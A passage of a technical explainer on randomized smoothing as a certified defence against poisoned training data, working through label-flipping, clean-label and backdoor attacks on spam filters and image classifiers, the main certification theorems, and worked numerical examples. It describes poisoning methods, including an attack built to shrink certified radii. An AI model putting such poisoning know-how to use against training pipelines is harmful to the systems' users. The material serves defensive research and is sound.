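# Randomized smoothing over training labels and the training process

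## What does a certificate against poisoned training data promise?

A learned classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes by a rule it gets from a training set. The set contains n examples, each an input, such as a message or an image, with a label that names its class. In a data poisoning attack, someone changes part of this set so that the trained model makes the errors they want. Randomized smoothing produces a certificate, which is a proof that one prediction would stay the same under a limited change to the data. The defender adds random noise many times, classifies each noisy version, and takes the majority vote. Researchers first used the method against attackers who alter the input at the moment of classification, and from 2020 they also applied it to training data.

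### Poisoning a spam filter

Spam filters are easy targets because they learn from messages that strangers write and users label. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues reported in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* that an attacker with access to 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless. They also showed focused attacks that kept a victim from receiving particular emails.

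Suppose an attacker wants one advertisement for fake watches to reach people's inboxes. In a label-flipping attack, the attacker opens accounts with the mail provider and marks similar advertisements as legitimate. This makes some of the training labels false but leaves the texts unchanged.

In a clean-label attack, the attacker manipulates the training texts but their labels remain correct, so checking the labels would not reveal the attack. For example, an attacker who plans to send an advertisement might first send genuine newsletters that use many of the same words. Users rightly accept the newsletters, and the filter learns to associate those words with wanted mail.

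In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern, called the trigger, in the training messages, such as an odd reference number in the footer of messages labelled legitimate. The trained filter then behaves normally on ordinary mail but lets through any spam containing that number. Backdoors overlap with the other two types, since the trigger can be in mislabelled or correctly labelled messages. The attacker must also add the trigger to the test message, so a proof against backdoors must allow for changes at test time too.

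### Average guarantees and pointwise certificates

Testing a filter against known attacks doesn't show whether it will withstand new ones. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) looked for a bound that would hold against every attack of a given size. In their setup, the attacker knows the defender's algorithm and the clean data, and adds poisoned examples to that data. The defender removes outliers, such as points too far from the centre of their class, and fits a classifier to the rest.

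The bound limits the average test loss, a numerical penalty for wrong or barely right answers. If the data set is large enough, the test loss is close to the loss on the clean training data. That loss is at most the combined loss on clean and poisoned data, since no example contributes a negative amount. An algorithm can bound the worst case of the combined loss, provided that removing outliers from the clean data hardly affects the model. Because of these two conditions, Steinhardt and colleagues call their upper bounds approximate.

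Their results depended heavily on the data set and on how the defender found the outliers. When the defender knew the true class centres, no attack they considered pushed the error above 4% on two image tasks (handwritten 1s against 7s, and dogs against fish), even with 30% poisoned data added. The certified upper bounds were 7% and 10%. When the defender had to estimate the centres from the poisoned data, 30% poison raised the error on the digits to 40%. On film reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%, even against the defender who knew the centres. A later paper, *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), presented attacks on this whole family of defences, which clean the data before training.

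Even a valid bound on average error doesn't rule out the watch seller's attack. If at most 4% of 10,000 test messages are misclassified, there could still be 400 errors, and the attacker's one advertisement could be among them. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) made this objection to the earlier certified defences in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* and proposed a separate guarantee for each prediction. They had in mind decisions such as loans and parole, where a low average error does little for a person who is wrongly refused.

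Their alternative is the pointwise certificate. Take a training set S, a test input x, and a procedure that trains on S and then classifies x. A pointwise certificate is a proof that the procedure returns the same class for x on every training set within a stated distance of S. For label flips, the distance is the number of labels on which two training sets differ, and the certified radius is the largest number of flips the proof covers. If the certified radius is 20, flipping any 20 training labels would not have changed how the filter classified that message.

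Other attacks have to be measured in different units. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, describe the attacker by four limits: how many training examples may change, how far each one's input may move, how far its label may move, and how far the test input may move. Their attacker may replace examples but not insert or delete them, whereas the 2017 attacker could only add them. They note that most certified defences report a single number for one of these limits. To interpret a radius, a reader therefore needs to know which changes it counts.

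The certificate guarantees that changing up to r training examples would not change the prediction, but the prediction may still be wrong. As Rosenfeld (2020) writes in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, "if it's wrong, it would have been wrong anyways." The guarantee is useful even when the defender computes the certificate from data that is already poisoned. If the attacker changed at most r examples, the clean training set lies within distance r of the poisoned one. A certificate of radius r computed on the poisoned set therefore covers the clean set too, so training on clean data would have given the same prediction. The defender doesn't need to know which examples the attacker changed, but does need some other reason to believe that there were no more than r, because the certificate does not establish that limit.

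A filter that passes every message is useless, yet it has an unlimited radius on every input because its predictions never change. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier both gets right and certifies at a given radius. If a filter classifies 90 of 100 test messages correctly, and 60 of those 90 have a radius of at least 20 flips, its certified accuracy at 20 flips is 60%. The 60% is also a lower bound on the filter's accuracy on those messages, even against an attacker who can choose a different set of 20 flips for each one. Certified accuracy never rises as the radius grows.

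### Smoothing a test input

The proof technique was developed for attacks on test images rather than training data. An attacker can often make an image classifier fail by adding a perturbation to the test image that a person would not notice. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved what became the standard guarantee against such perturbations in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Earlier work had proposed randomized smoothing, but its proofs certified smaller radii than the method actually guarantees.

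Start with any classifier f and a test input x. Add Gaussian noise to x, independently in every pixel and with standard deviation σ (sigma), and let f classify the result. Over all possible noise, f returns some class most often, and that class is the prediction of the smoothed classifier. Call its share of the votes p. With two classes, Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed prediction stays the same for every perturbation of x shorter than

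R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

Length here means Euclidean length, the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixels. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function (CDF), so a standard normal variable falls below Φ⁻¹(p) with probability p. It equals 0 at p = 0.5, about 1.28 at p = 0.9 and about 2.33 at p = 0.99. A bare majority therefore gives a radius of zero, and the radius grows with the margin of the vote.

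The argument assumes the worst about f, given only that f votes for class A on a share p of the noise cloud around x. When the attacker moves x by δ, the cloud moves with it. A's share falls the most if all of A's votes lie on the side away from the move, behind a flat boundary at right angles to δ. That boundary starts Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the centre of the cloud. The move brings the centre ‖δ‖/σ standard deviations closer to it, where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ, and leaves A with a share of Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ). A keeps a majority if ‖δ‖ is less than the radius σ Φ⁻¹(p). With more than two classes, the radius is σ/2 times the difference between Φ⁻¹ of the winner's share and Φ⁻¹ of the runner-up's.

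This holds for any f, including a neural network of any size, which is why the method could be used on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, when other certified defences could not. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5, using a smoothed classifier that was right on 67% when nobody attacked it. The best figure at a radius of 3.0 was 12%. A perturbation of length 1.0 could change a single pixel by its full range of 255 steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each. More noise allows larger radii but lowers accuracy, because f has to recognise the object through the noise, so they trained f on noisy images.

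The formula is also the best possible if we know only p about f. For a particular f it can be far too pessimistic, so a small radius is weak evidence that an attack exists. Cohen and colleagues construct a classifier whose smoothed prediction is the same everywhere, even though the certified radius at one point can be made arbitrarily close to zero.

### From a count of votes to a radius

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the defender draws N noisy copies, counts the votes, and calculates a lower bound on p that holds with high probability. Cohen and colleagues used the Clopper-Pearson method, which finds the smallest p that would give a count at least as high as the observed one with a probability no lower than a failure probability chosen in advance.

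The calculation is easy when all the votes agree. If the true share is p, then N unanimous votes occur with probability p^N. Setting this equal to a failure probability of 0.001 with N = 1,000 gives p = 0.001^(1/1000), or about 0.9931. So p is at least 0.9931, and the certified radius is σ Φ⁻¹(0.9931), about 2.46σ. The true share may well be 1 and the true radius unlimited, but 1,000 votes cannot establish that. More votes help slowly:

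| Votes, all for one class | Lower bound on p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |

A few dissenting votes shrink the radius considerably. If 10 of the 1,000 votes go to another class, the lower bound drops to about 0.976 and the radius to about 1.98σ. Using the raw share of 0.99 in the formula would give 2.33σ, which the sample does not support.

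Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class, then a fresh 100,000 to compute a lower bound on its share. If the bound was one half or less, the procedure abstained. The failure probability of 0.001 applies to each certificate separately, so up to ten false certificates can be expected among 10,000 certified test inputs. On ImageNet the procedure took 110 seconds per image, which is tolerable because each vote needs only one pass through a trained network. When the noise is on the training data, each vote needs a newly trained model, which limits the number of votes much more severely.

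### Poisoning a smoothed classifier

The guarantee for test inputs applies to a fixed model f. If an attacker has tampered with the training set, the defender certifies a model that the attacker influenced. The certificates are still valid for that model, but the certified radii may be very small.

*How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2020) presents an attack designed to do this. In this clean-label attack, the attacker alters the training images of one target class, changing each pixel by at most a small epsilon, and leaves the labels alone. The attacker chooses the alterations by solving two nested problems. In the inner problem, the attacker trains a model on the poisoned data just as the victim would, including the noise. In the outer problem, the attacker adjusts the poison to minimize the resulting model's average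 certified radius on clean images of the target class, counting misclassified images as zero.

In a one-dimensional example, two classes of equal size lie on a line, and training places the boundary midway between their means. The attacker shifts every training point in the left class to the left by epsilon, which moves that class's mean by epsilon and the boundary by epsilon/2. The test points have not moved, so each correctly classified test point on the left is now epsilon/2 closer to the boundary. For a linear classifier, the distance to the boundary is the certified radius, so the radius shrinks by the same amount. Mehra and colleagues proved that the attacker cannot do better than this as long as epsilon is smaller than the gap between the two means.

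The damage was much larger with neural networks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the attack targeted the class "Ship" with σ = 0.25 and an epsilon of 0.03. The average certified radius fell from 0.52 to 0.06, and the share of ships that the model classified correctly with a positive radius fell from 86% to 27%. The average perturbation that a direct attack needed to fool the smoothed classifier also shrank, from 1.75 to 0.13, which shows that the loss did not come from a loose bound.

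That is the paper's strongest result. Models trained with MACER and SmoothAdv, two more elaborate methods, lost less of their radius. On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, SmoothAdv models lost only 25 to 27%, so the "more than 30%" in the paper's abstract is not true of every setting. The attacker also has a great deal of access, since "Ship" is one of ten classes and the attack works on the class as a whole.

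A defender might have felt safe training with Gaussian noise on the images. In one comparison, poison designed against ordinary training cut accuracy on ships from 93% to under 1% when the victim trained without noise, but only from 88.8% to 88.4% when the victim trained with it. The protection disappeared once the attacker took the noise into account. Adding noise to the images during training comes with no proof about changes to the training set. To get one, the defender has to smooth the whole procedure of training and predicting, with the training set as its input.

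## How can smoothing apply to a training set instead of a test input?

Training and prediction together form a single function h(S, x), the base learner, which trains on the set S and returns a class for the test input x.

The guarantee of Cohen and colleagues holds for any function, so the function need not be a trained model. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore used the whole base learner as the function and added noise to the training set instead of the test input.

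To smooth its spam filter, the mail provider copies its training set, flips each label in the copy with a small probability q, trains a filter on the copy and uses it to classify the watch advertisement. It repeats this with fresh flips until it has N votes. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the base learner would return most often under such flips, and the vote share p is the probability of that class. The watch seller's false labels are now mixed with random false labels, so a noisy copy of the poisoned set could often have come from the clean set too. If the two sets produce nearly the same noisy copies, they also produce nearly the same votes.

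The noise has to be added to the part of the training data that the attacker changes. Rosenfeld and colleagues recommend randomizing whichever part the defender wants to protect. For example, random label flips give no protection against altered message texts, because flipping a label can't turn one text into another.

Although x is an argument of h, the training step doesn't use it, so the provider can train the N filters once and use them for every incoming message.

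### A distance and a margin

Let μ be the distribution of noisy copies of the training set at hand, and ρ the distribution of noisy copies of some other training set. Rosenfeld and colleagues define a smoothing guarantee by two ingredients: a distance d(μ, ρ) between the distributions, and a margin function m(p), which converts a vote share into a permitted distance. The guarantee holds if, for every function with two possible outputs, the majority vote is the same under μ and ρ whenever

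d(μ, ρ) ≤ m(p).

Here p is the winning class's vote share under μ. In the guarantee for test images, d is the length of the perturbation divided by σ, and m(p) is Φ⁻¹(p), so the radius is again σ Φ⁻¹(p). The same idea applies to more than two classes but requires more notation.

The distance depends on the noise and the attack but not on the learner, so it can be calculated once on paper. The vote share depends on the learner and the data, and the defender usually has to train models to measure it.

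### Telling noisy clean data from noisy poisoned data

*RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020), a paper on backdoor attacks, derives a general condition from the theory of statistical tests. A hypothetical statistician who knows the clean training set, the poisoned one and the noise distribution receives one noisy set and has to decide which of the two it came from. She can raise a false alarm on clean data (a type I error) or miss the poison (a type II error). T(a) is the lowest miss rate that any test can reach with a false-alarm rate of at most a. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the best test raises the alarm when the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the noisy set under poisoning divided by its probability under clean data, exceeds a threshold.

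She could also use the base learner as a test, though usually a weak one. She trains it on the noisy set, classifies x, and raises the alarm unless the prediction is A, the winning class. On clean data, A gets a share p_A of the votes, so her false-alarm rate is 1 − p_A. On poisoned data, she misses the poison exactly when the learner still predicts A, so her miss rate equals A's new vote share. Since no test can do better than T, that share is at least T(1 − p_A).

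A similar argument limits every other class. Suppose no other class has more than a share p_B on clean data, and the statistician raises the alarm only when the learner answers B. Her false-alarm rate is at most p_B, and her miss rate is one minus B's new share. B's new share is therefore at most 1 − T(p_B). A stays ahead if

T(1 − p_A) + T(p_B) > 1.

This is Theorem 1 of *RAB*. With two classes and p_B = 1 − p, the condition becomes T(1 − p) > 1/2. Without an attack, the statistician can do no better than toss a biased coin, so T(a) = 1 − a and the condition reduces to p_A > p_B. A stronger attack makes the two sources easier to tell apart, which lowers T.

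The theorem allows noise on the test input, the training inputs or both. It includes the earlier guarantee for images as the case where only the test input is noisy. Adding Gaussian noise to the training inputs gives the same kind of radius, but it applies to the combined change across all of them.

Weber and colleagues state the theorem for noise added to numerical inputs, but labels need a version for discrete noise. Lee, Yuan and colleagues had already derived guarantees for discrete noise on test inputs in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (2019), and Rosenfeld and colleagues extended these to training labels.

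### Three labels and two flips

Take a training set of three examples, all labelled 1, and a learner that ignores the inputs and predicts the majority label. The defender flips each label with probability q = 0.2. The learner answers 1 if at least two of the three noisy labels are 1, so

p = 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896.

Now an attacker changes the first label, or the first two, to 0. The noise on the untouched labels has the same distribution as before, so only the changed labels help distinguish the clean training set from the poisoned one.

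| Attack | Changed labels, as they appear in the noisy copy | Probability before the attack | Probability after | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One flip | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1/4 |
| One flip | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 |
| Two flips | both 1 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 1/16 |
| Two flips | one of each | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Two flips | both 0 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 16 |

The worst-case calculation uses only the learner's vote share of 0.896 and ignores the fact that the learner takes a majority. The attack does the most damage when the learner votes for class 1 on the copies with the lowest likelihood ratio, because the attack makes those copies much rarer.

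With one flip, these are the copies whose first label is 1. They supply 0.8 of the vote before the attack and only 0.2 after it. The remaining 0.096 has to come from copies whose first label is 0. Those copies become four times as likely, so their share grows to 0.384. Class 1 keeps at least 0.2 + 0.384 = 0.584 of the vote, which is a majority, so the defender can certify one flip.

With two flips, the copies in which both changed labels appear as 1 supply 0.64 of the vote before the attack and 0.04 after it. Copies in which only one of them appears as 1 supply another 0.256, and their probability does not change. The total after the attack is 0.296, so class 1 may lose its majority. The defender therefore cannot certify two flips, and the certified radius is one flip.

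We can compare these bounds with the majority learner's actual vote share. After one flip, the labels are 0, 1, 1. With probability 0.64, the last two labels both stay 1, and the learner outputs 1 regardless of the first label. With probability 0.32, exactly one of them stays 1, and the learner outputs 1 only if the noise turns the first label back to 1, which happens with probability 0.2. The true vote share is therefore 0.64 + 0.32 × 0.2 = 0.704, well above the bound of 0.584.

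After two flips, the true share is 0.296, which equals the bound, so the majority learner is one of the worst learners for this attack. The smoothed classifier switches to class 0, as it should, because two of the three labels are now 0.

### In what sense the bound is tight

Theorem 2 of *RAB* addresses the gap between 0.584 and 0.704. If an attack violates the condition in Theorem 1, some base learner has the same vote shares on the original data but changes its prediction under that attack. A defender who knows only the vote shares therefore cannot certify anything more. The theorem assumes that the leftover votes, those for neither A nor B, can be spread over the remaining classes without any of them overtaking B. With two classes there are no leftover votes, so the shares of A and B must add up to one.

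Weber and colleagues prove this by building the bad learner from the statistician's best tests. It compares the noisy training set with the original and votes for A when the best test would accept the set as clean. For one flip in the three-label example, this learner answers 1 whenever the first noisy label is 1, and with probability 0.48 when that label is 0. Its vote share is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.48 = 0.896 before the attack and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.48 = 0.584 after it. The learner has to randomize because the likelihood ratio takes only a few distinct values across the eight possible noisy copies. With Gaussian noise the ratio varies continuously, so the worst learner doesn't need to randomize.

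Nobody would train a spam filter whose answer depends on one particular training label. Real learners can withstand more label flips than their certificates guarantee, as the majority learner does with one flip. To prove this extra robustness, the defender would have to use some fact about the learner besides its vote share. Rose and Oprea list this among the open problems for their method, which also ignores the properties of the learner and the data set.

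### Noise with a limited range

The choice of noise can rule out a certificate in advance. Suppose the defender adds noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 to a single number, and the attacker shifts that number by more than 1. The noisy clean values and noisy poisoned values then have no point in common. The statistician can identify the source from one observation, so T is zero and the condition in Theorem 1 would require 0 > 1. Proposition 1 of *RAB* states that the condition fails whenever the two noise distributions do not overlap, whatever the vote shares are.

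Overlap alone does not guarantee that the prediction stays A. If the attacker shifts the number by s, with s below 1, a share s of the clean noise falls outside the range of the poisoned noise. In the worst case, A loses a share s of the votes and keeps p − s. Even a unanimous vote therefore certifies only shifts below 0.5, which is half the range that the proposition does not rule out.

Gaussian noise has no such limit, because every value is possible from every starting point. A vote share close enough to 1 can certify a shift of any size. Likewise, when q is above zero, label noise can turn any set of labels into any other. With q = 0 there is no noise, so a single flip separates the two distributions completely. With q = 0.5 the noisy labels are completely random, so no flip can change the vote, but the labels also contain no information for the learner to use.

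Between these extremes, more noise does not always give a larger radius. In the three-label example, q = 0.1 gives a vote share of 0.972 and a worst-case share of 0.748 after one flip. Raising q to 0.3 lowers these shares to 0.784 and 0.496, and the second is just short of a majority.

A very small q creates a different problem, because the defender must train many more models. With two classes, the defender can certify one flip only if the losing class has less than q/(2(1 − q)) of the vote. That limit is 12.5% at q = 0.2 but only about 0.05% at q = 0.001. To show that the share is below 0.05% with a failure probability of 0.001, the defender would need roughly 13,800 trained models that all agree.

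### Distances that are easier to compute

The statistician's best test is easy to find for three labels or for Gaussian noise, but hard to find when the defender combines several kinds of noise. Rose and Oprea, for example, draw a random sample of k training examples and then add noise to the inputs and labels in the sample. If they draw with replacement, there are n^k possible samples, and the likelihood ratio involves a sum over all of them. Every new combination of noise and attack would also need its own derivation.

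Dvijotham, Hayes and colleagues proposed another route in 2020, in *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences*. An f-divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another. Take a convex function f with f(1) = 0, apply it to the likelihood ratio ρ/μ, and average over noisy copies drawn from μ:

D_f(ρ‖μ) = E_μ[f(ρ/μ)].

Different choices of f give different measures. The best known is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, with f(u) = u log u.

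To use such a measure, the defender works out the largest divergence τ that the attacker can cause. Because the votes are computed from the noisy copies, and processing data cannot increase an f-divergence, the vote shares after the attack lie within τ of the shares before it. The defender then solves a small optimization problem over three numbers, the vote shares of the winner, the runner-up and all other classes combined. The prediction is certified if the winner stays ahead for every set of shares within τ of the original shares.

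For two classes and the KL divergence, we can solve the problem by hand. The attacker has to move the shares from (p, 1 − p) to (1/2, 1/2), and the divergence between these pairs is

m(p) = −½ log(4p(1 − p)).

Rosenfeld and colleagues give this as the margin function for the KL divergence. In the three-label example it equals about 0.49. Changing one label gives a divergence of 0.6 log 4, about 0.83, which exceeds the margin, so the KL certificate fails for one flip even though the best test showed that one flip is safe. The KL divergence guarantees only that class 1 keeps at least about 36% of the vote.

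The loss occurs because the calculation allows for every distribution within the KL limit, including many that no attacker can produce by flipping a label. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) explains that the method replaces the attacker's real options with a larger set. A certificate that holds for the larger set is valid, but it may be smaller than necessary.

### Why hockey-stick divergences recover the tight bound

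The hockey-stick divergences avoid this loss. There is one for each number β, and the name comes from the graph of f, which is flat up to β and then rises in a straight line. For β of at least 1, the divergence of order β is

H_β = the largest value of ρ(E) − β μ(E) over all events E.

An event here is any set of noisy training sets, such as those on which the learner answers 0. Before the attack, that event has probability 1 − p. Its probability afterwards is at most β(1 − p) + H_β, so class 1 keeps at least

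1 − β(1 − p) − H_β.

In the three-label example, with p = 0.896, the bound varies with β as follows. A dash means the formula gives a negative number and so proves nothing.

| β | H_β, one flip | Class 1 keeps at least | H_β, two flips | Class 1 keeps at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.296 | 0.60 | 0.296 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.392 | 0.56 | 0.232 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.584 | 0.48 | 0.104 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.168 | 0.32 | – |

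The best entries are 0.584 for one flip, at β = 4, and 0.296 for two flips, at β = 1, and they match the bounds from the best test. In each case, the best β is the likelihood ratio of the copies on which the worst learner used up its votes for class 1.

This works in general because T, the lowest possible miss rate plotted against the false-alarm rate, is a convex curve. Each β gives a straight line that lies on or below the curve, and at each point the highest of these lines touches it. A defender who knows H_β for every β therefore knows all of T. Dvijotham and colleagues showed that two well-chosen orders are enough when there is a winner and a runner-up, as Rose and Oprea explain in their summary.

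H_β is hard to compute for the worst attack. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* describes using all the hockey-stick divergences as infeasible in practice, and Dvijotham and colleagues used them only for Gaussian noise. The KL divergence and the related Rényi divergences are looser but much easier to handle. When the noise is independent across training examples, the divergences for the individual examples add up.

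Rose and Oprea have since narrowed this gap. They give formulas for the hockey-stick divergences of Gaussian noise and label flips, and compute those of Laplace noise numerically. They also combine the formulas to cover independent noise on inputs and labels. They have a formula for uniform noise too, but the worst attack is harder to find, so they use a looser bound.

The f-divergence argument does not depend on where the noise is added. *CRFL* (2021), a defence for models that many participants train together, applies it to noise on the trained model's parameters.

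### What the proof requires in practice

The training set may already be poisoned, so Weber and colleagues measure the vote shares on the poisoned set and apply Theorem 1 to the shift from that set back to the clean one.

The certificate remains valid, but poisoning can make it smaller. Suppose an attacker has already flipped one of the three labels, so that the defender holds 0, 1, 1. The vote share is now 0.704, and the worst-case share after one further change is 0.704/4 = 0.176, so the defender cannot certify the prediction against another flip. The prediction is still 1, and the defender could have certified it with the clean labels. Certified accuracy therefore depends on whether researchers measured the vote shares on clean or poisoned training data.

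In the toy example we know p exactly, because there are only eight possible noisy copies. A defender who must estimate p may need many models. To certify one flip at q = 0.2, the defender must show that p exceeds 0.875. If 896 of 1,000 models vote for class 1, the lower bound on p is about 0.863 at a failure probability of 0.001, which is too low. With 8,960 of 10,000 votes, the bound rises to about 0.886, which is high enough.

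A certificate also applies to the exact smoothed classifier, which would take infinitely many models to evaluate. If the clean set is near the edge of the certified radius, the winning class may have only slightly more than half of the vote on that set. A defender who trained N models on it could see the other class win by chance, or have to abstain.

The attacker may know the training procedure and the noise distribution, but must not know the noise draws when choosing the poison. If the mail provider used a published random seed, the attacker could work out which labels the noise would flip in each copy and pick the poison that misleads that sample of votes. The count would no longer be a fair estimate of p, and the stated failure probability would not hold. The same problem arises if the attacker can inspect the N trained models and search for a message on which they give a misleading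 count, because the failure probability for a single message assumes that the sender chose it without seeing the models.

Randomness inside the learner is less of a problem. A neural network usually starts from random weights and is trained on examples in random order, so training twice on the same data can give different predictions. Weber and colleagues treat the base learner as a deterministic function, which is correct if the defender fixes the learner's random seed. The seed can be public, because the proof holds for every such function. Rose and Oprea instead average over the learner's randomness, which also gives a fixed function of the data, and they fix a rule for breaking ties.

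Finally, the protected data must affect the prediction only through its noised version. If the provider flips labels at random but chooses the filter's settings by looking at the original labels, an attacker can influence those settings directly. The message texts need no noise here, because a label-flipping attacker doesn't change them.

Rosenfeld and colleagues' classifier appears to have a small gap of this kind. They fit a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients, and they set the penalty's strength partly from the error of a linear fit to the training labels. Their proof keeps the penalty fixed while the labels change, so the certificate strictly covers only training sets that lead to the same penalty, although flipping a few labels among thousands would hardly change it. A defender could close the gap by choosing the penalty without the labels, or by choosing it again from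 the noisy labels in each run.

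## How is a prediction certified against flipped training labels?

Rosenfeld and colleagues supplied the two things the mail provider still needs to certify a prediction against flipped labels: a formula that converts the vote share into a number of flips, and a way to find the vote share without training thousands of filters.

### From a vote share to a number of flips

Call the classes 0 and 1, and flip each of the n training labels independently with probability q, where q is below one half. Suppose an attacker's labels differ from the provider's on r examples. Because the random flips are independent, the KL divergence between the two noisy label sets is the sum of the divergences for the individual labels. Labels that the attacker left alone add nothing. A changed label has a given value with probability 1 − q in one set and q in the other, so it adds

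D = (1 − q) log((1 − q)/q) + q log(q/(1 − q)) = (1 − 2q) log((1 − q)/q).

The total is rD. The KL certificate requires this total to be no larger than the margin, −½ log(4p(1 − p)), so Rosenfeld and colleagues certify every r that satisfies

r ≤ −log(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) log((1 − q)/q)).

In the three-label example the right-hand side is 0.59, so the formula certifies no flips.

The number of training examples does not appear in the formula and affects the certificate only through p, since twenty flips usually change the vote less in a large training set than in a small one. Raising the noise level q lowers D, which is 4.50 at q = 0.01, 0.83 at q = 0.2 and 0.08 at q = 0.4. A given vote share therefore certifies about ten times as many flips at q = 0.4 as at q = 0.2, but noisier labels also make the vote closer.

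### The tighter combinatorial bound

Lee and colleagues give a procedure that finds the best possible bound for this kind of noise, generalizing the calculation we did by hand for three labels. The procedure can also be run in reverse to find the smallest p that keeps a majority after r flips. This threshold depends on q and r but not on the model, so the defender can compute a list of thresholds once and check each prediction against it.

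With two classes the list is short work. All that matters is how many of the r changed labels appear with their original value. That leaves r + 1 groups, whose probabilities are binomial. At q = 0.2 the losing class may have at most these shares of the vote:

| Flips to certify | KL formula | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 0.91% | 3.1% |
| 5 | 0.0061% | 0.30% |
| 10 | 0.0000015% | 0.0035% |

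If the losing class has 0.003% of the vote, the KL formula certifies five flips and the tight bound certifies ten. Rosenfeld and colleagues also found that the tight bound certifies about twice as many flips at q = 0.4. The difference arises because the KL formula requires a losing share below about e^(−2rD)/4, while the true threshold shrinks roughly as e^(−rD).

Rosenfeld and colleagues warn that computing the thresholds can take a long time, and their published algorithm uses the KL formula. Lee and colleagues needed about four days for each noise level and radius on ImageNet, but less than a second on MNIST. They used very large exact integers because rounding would have left errors of unknown size in the certificate. The computation is much easier for binary labels than for colour images, so computing time seems a weak reason to use the KL formula and give up half the radius.

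The tight bound uses no information about the learner except its vote share. Lee and colleagues measured how many safe test images a bound of this kind fails to certify, by trying every possible change of one or two pixels in black-and-white MNIST digits. For one-pixel changes, they had certified 92.1% of the images, and the exhaustive search showed that 95.4% were safe. For two-pixel changes, they had certified 77.4%, and 92.6% were safe.

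### Training once

The vote share is harder to get, and Rosenfeld calls estimating it by repeated training "wildly intractable". Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid repeated training by restricting the learner to linear regression on fixed features, which are numbers computed from the input, such as how often a word occurs in a message.

The rows of a matrix Z hold the features of the n training messages, a vector z holds the features of the test message, and a vector y holds the training labels. Least-squares regression chooses the coefficients β = (ZᵀZ)⁻¹Zᵀy, which minimize the sum of squared differences between Zβ and y. The filter computes the score zᵀβ and outputs 1 if the score is at least 1/2. With two classes, this regression is equivalent to Fisher's linear discriminant, a standard classifier.

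Substituting the solution into the score gives

score = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ, with w = Z(ZᵀZ)⁻¹z.

The weights w depend on the texts but not on the labels, so when the provider flips some labels at random, it can take the weighted sum of the new labels with the same w instead of training again. It can also compute the matrix Z(ZᵀZ)⁻¹ once and reuse it for every test message.

The majority learner in the three-label example is a small case of this. If every message has a single feature equal to 1, each weight is 1/3 and the score is the share of labels that equal 1.

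### Bounding the vote without sampling

The provider could now draw thousands of noisy label sets and count votes with little computation. Rosenfeld and colleagues remove the need for sampling. The noisy score is a sum of independent random terms, so a Chernoff bound limits the probability that it is far from its average.

Class 0 gets a vote only if the noisy score is at most 1/2. For any positive number t, the quantity e^(t(1/2 − score)) is at least 1 whenever that happens, and it is never negative. Its average is therefore at least as large as the probability that class 0 gets a vote. Because the noise is independent across labels, the average is a product:

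P(score ≤ 1/2) ≤ e^(t/2) × (one factor for each training label).

The factor is q + (1 − q)e^(−t·wᵢ) for a label recorded as 1, and (1 − q) + q·e^(−t·wᵢ) for a label recorded as 0. Every positive t gives a valid bound, so the defender looks for the t that gives the smallest one. The logarithm of the product is convex in t, and Newton's method, which repeatedly fits a parabola and moves to its lowest point, finds the minimum quickly. One minus the smallest bound is a lower bound on p, which the defender uses in the radius formula.

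Negative values of t bound the votes for class 1 in the same way, so a single search over all t covers both classes, and the sign of the best t gives the prediction. The procedure is deterministic, so the certificate has no failure probability. Each prediction takes one pass over the training set to compute the weights and a few more for Newton's method.

The bound can be loose. In the three-label example, its smallest value is 0.8³ = 0.512, at t ≈ 4.16, while class 0 actually gets 0.104 of the vote. Because 0.512 is more than one half, the bound doesn't prove that class 1 wins. In such cases the algorithm still predicts by the sign of t but certifies zero flips. Rosenfeld and colleagues chose this over abstaining so they could measure the classifier's ordinary accuracy.

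At t = 0, the slope of the function being minimized is 1/2 minus the average noisy score, so the best t is positive exactly when that average exceeds 1/2. The algorithm thus compares an average with 1/2, whereas the smoothed classifier counts votes. The two must agree if the Chernoff bound is below one half, but otherwise they may not. This leaves a narrow gap in the guarantee. The winner of the vote stays the same within the certified radius, but the Chernoff bound might be one half or more for some label sets there, and the proof doesn't establish that the algorithm's output would match the winner on those sets.

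### Where the radius gets lost

A slightly larger example shows how much precision each step loses. It has 31 training labels, all equal to 1, and uses the majority learner with q = 0.2. The Chernoff bound on the losing share is 0.8³¹, or 0.099%, and the exact share is 0.0088%.

| Losing share used | Flips certified by the KL formula | Flips certified by the tight bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.099% (Chernoff) | 3 | 6 |
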